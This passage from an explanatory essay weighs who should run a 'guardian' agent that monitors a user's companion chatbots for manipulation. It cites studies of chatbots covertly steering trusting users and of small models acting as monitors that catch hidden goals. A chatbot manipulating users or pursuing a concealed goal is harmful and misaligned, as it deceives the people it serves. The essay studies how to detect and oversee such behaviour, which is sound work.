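An independent firm has different incentives. If it charges a subscription, it has to seem useful, and frequent warnings are an easy way to do that. If its service is free, it may be tempted to sell what it learns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to go along with the chatbot's steering and less likely to report manipulation. A guardian could identify such users, and advertisers would pay for the list. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that companies that begin by serving users may later change direction, and that nobody has solved the technical problem of making an agent reliably loyal.

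A publicly run guardian wouldn't be under pressure to make money, but a government that could read a citizen's conversations with a companion app would be a greater danger than the app itself. Public bodies are better suited to jobs that don't involve reading anyone's record. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to support open models and affordable computing power. They also suggest credentials for agents, which could certify that an agent has a duty to act in its user's interests.

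Running the guardian on Dana's own device protects privacy best, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider it essential, although their own prototype used a model on the researchers' server. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues expected that capable agents would be unable to run on personal devices for some time, but Coco's observer now runs on expensive desktop hardware. The wardens study is encouraging for cheaper devices, because Gemma 3 4B, a very small open model, was one of the two wardens that best balanced stopping hidden goals with leaving honest advice alone. But it judged only one conversation at a time, and following three products for six months may take a stronger model.

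The best arrangement for Dana is probably open software from an independent non-profit, running on Dana's device. Auditors would test it on invented users and never receive real records. A regulator could require the platforms to give the software access. Somebody would have to pay for this, and past attempts to build alternatives to the platforms have often failed. A platform will probably offer its own guardian sooner, and Dana could reasonably use it for warnings about other companies' products, while using something else to check the platform itself.
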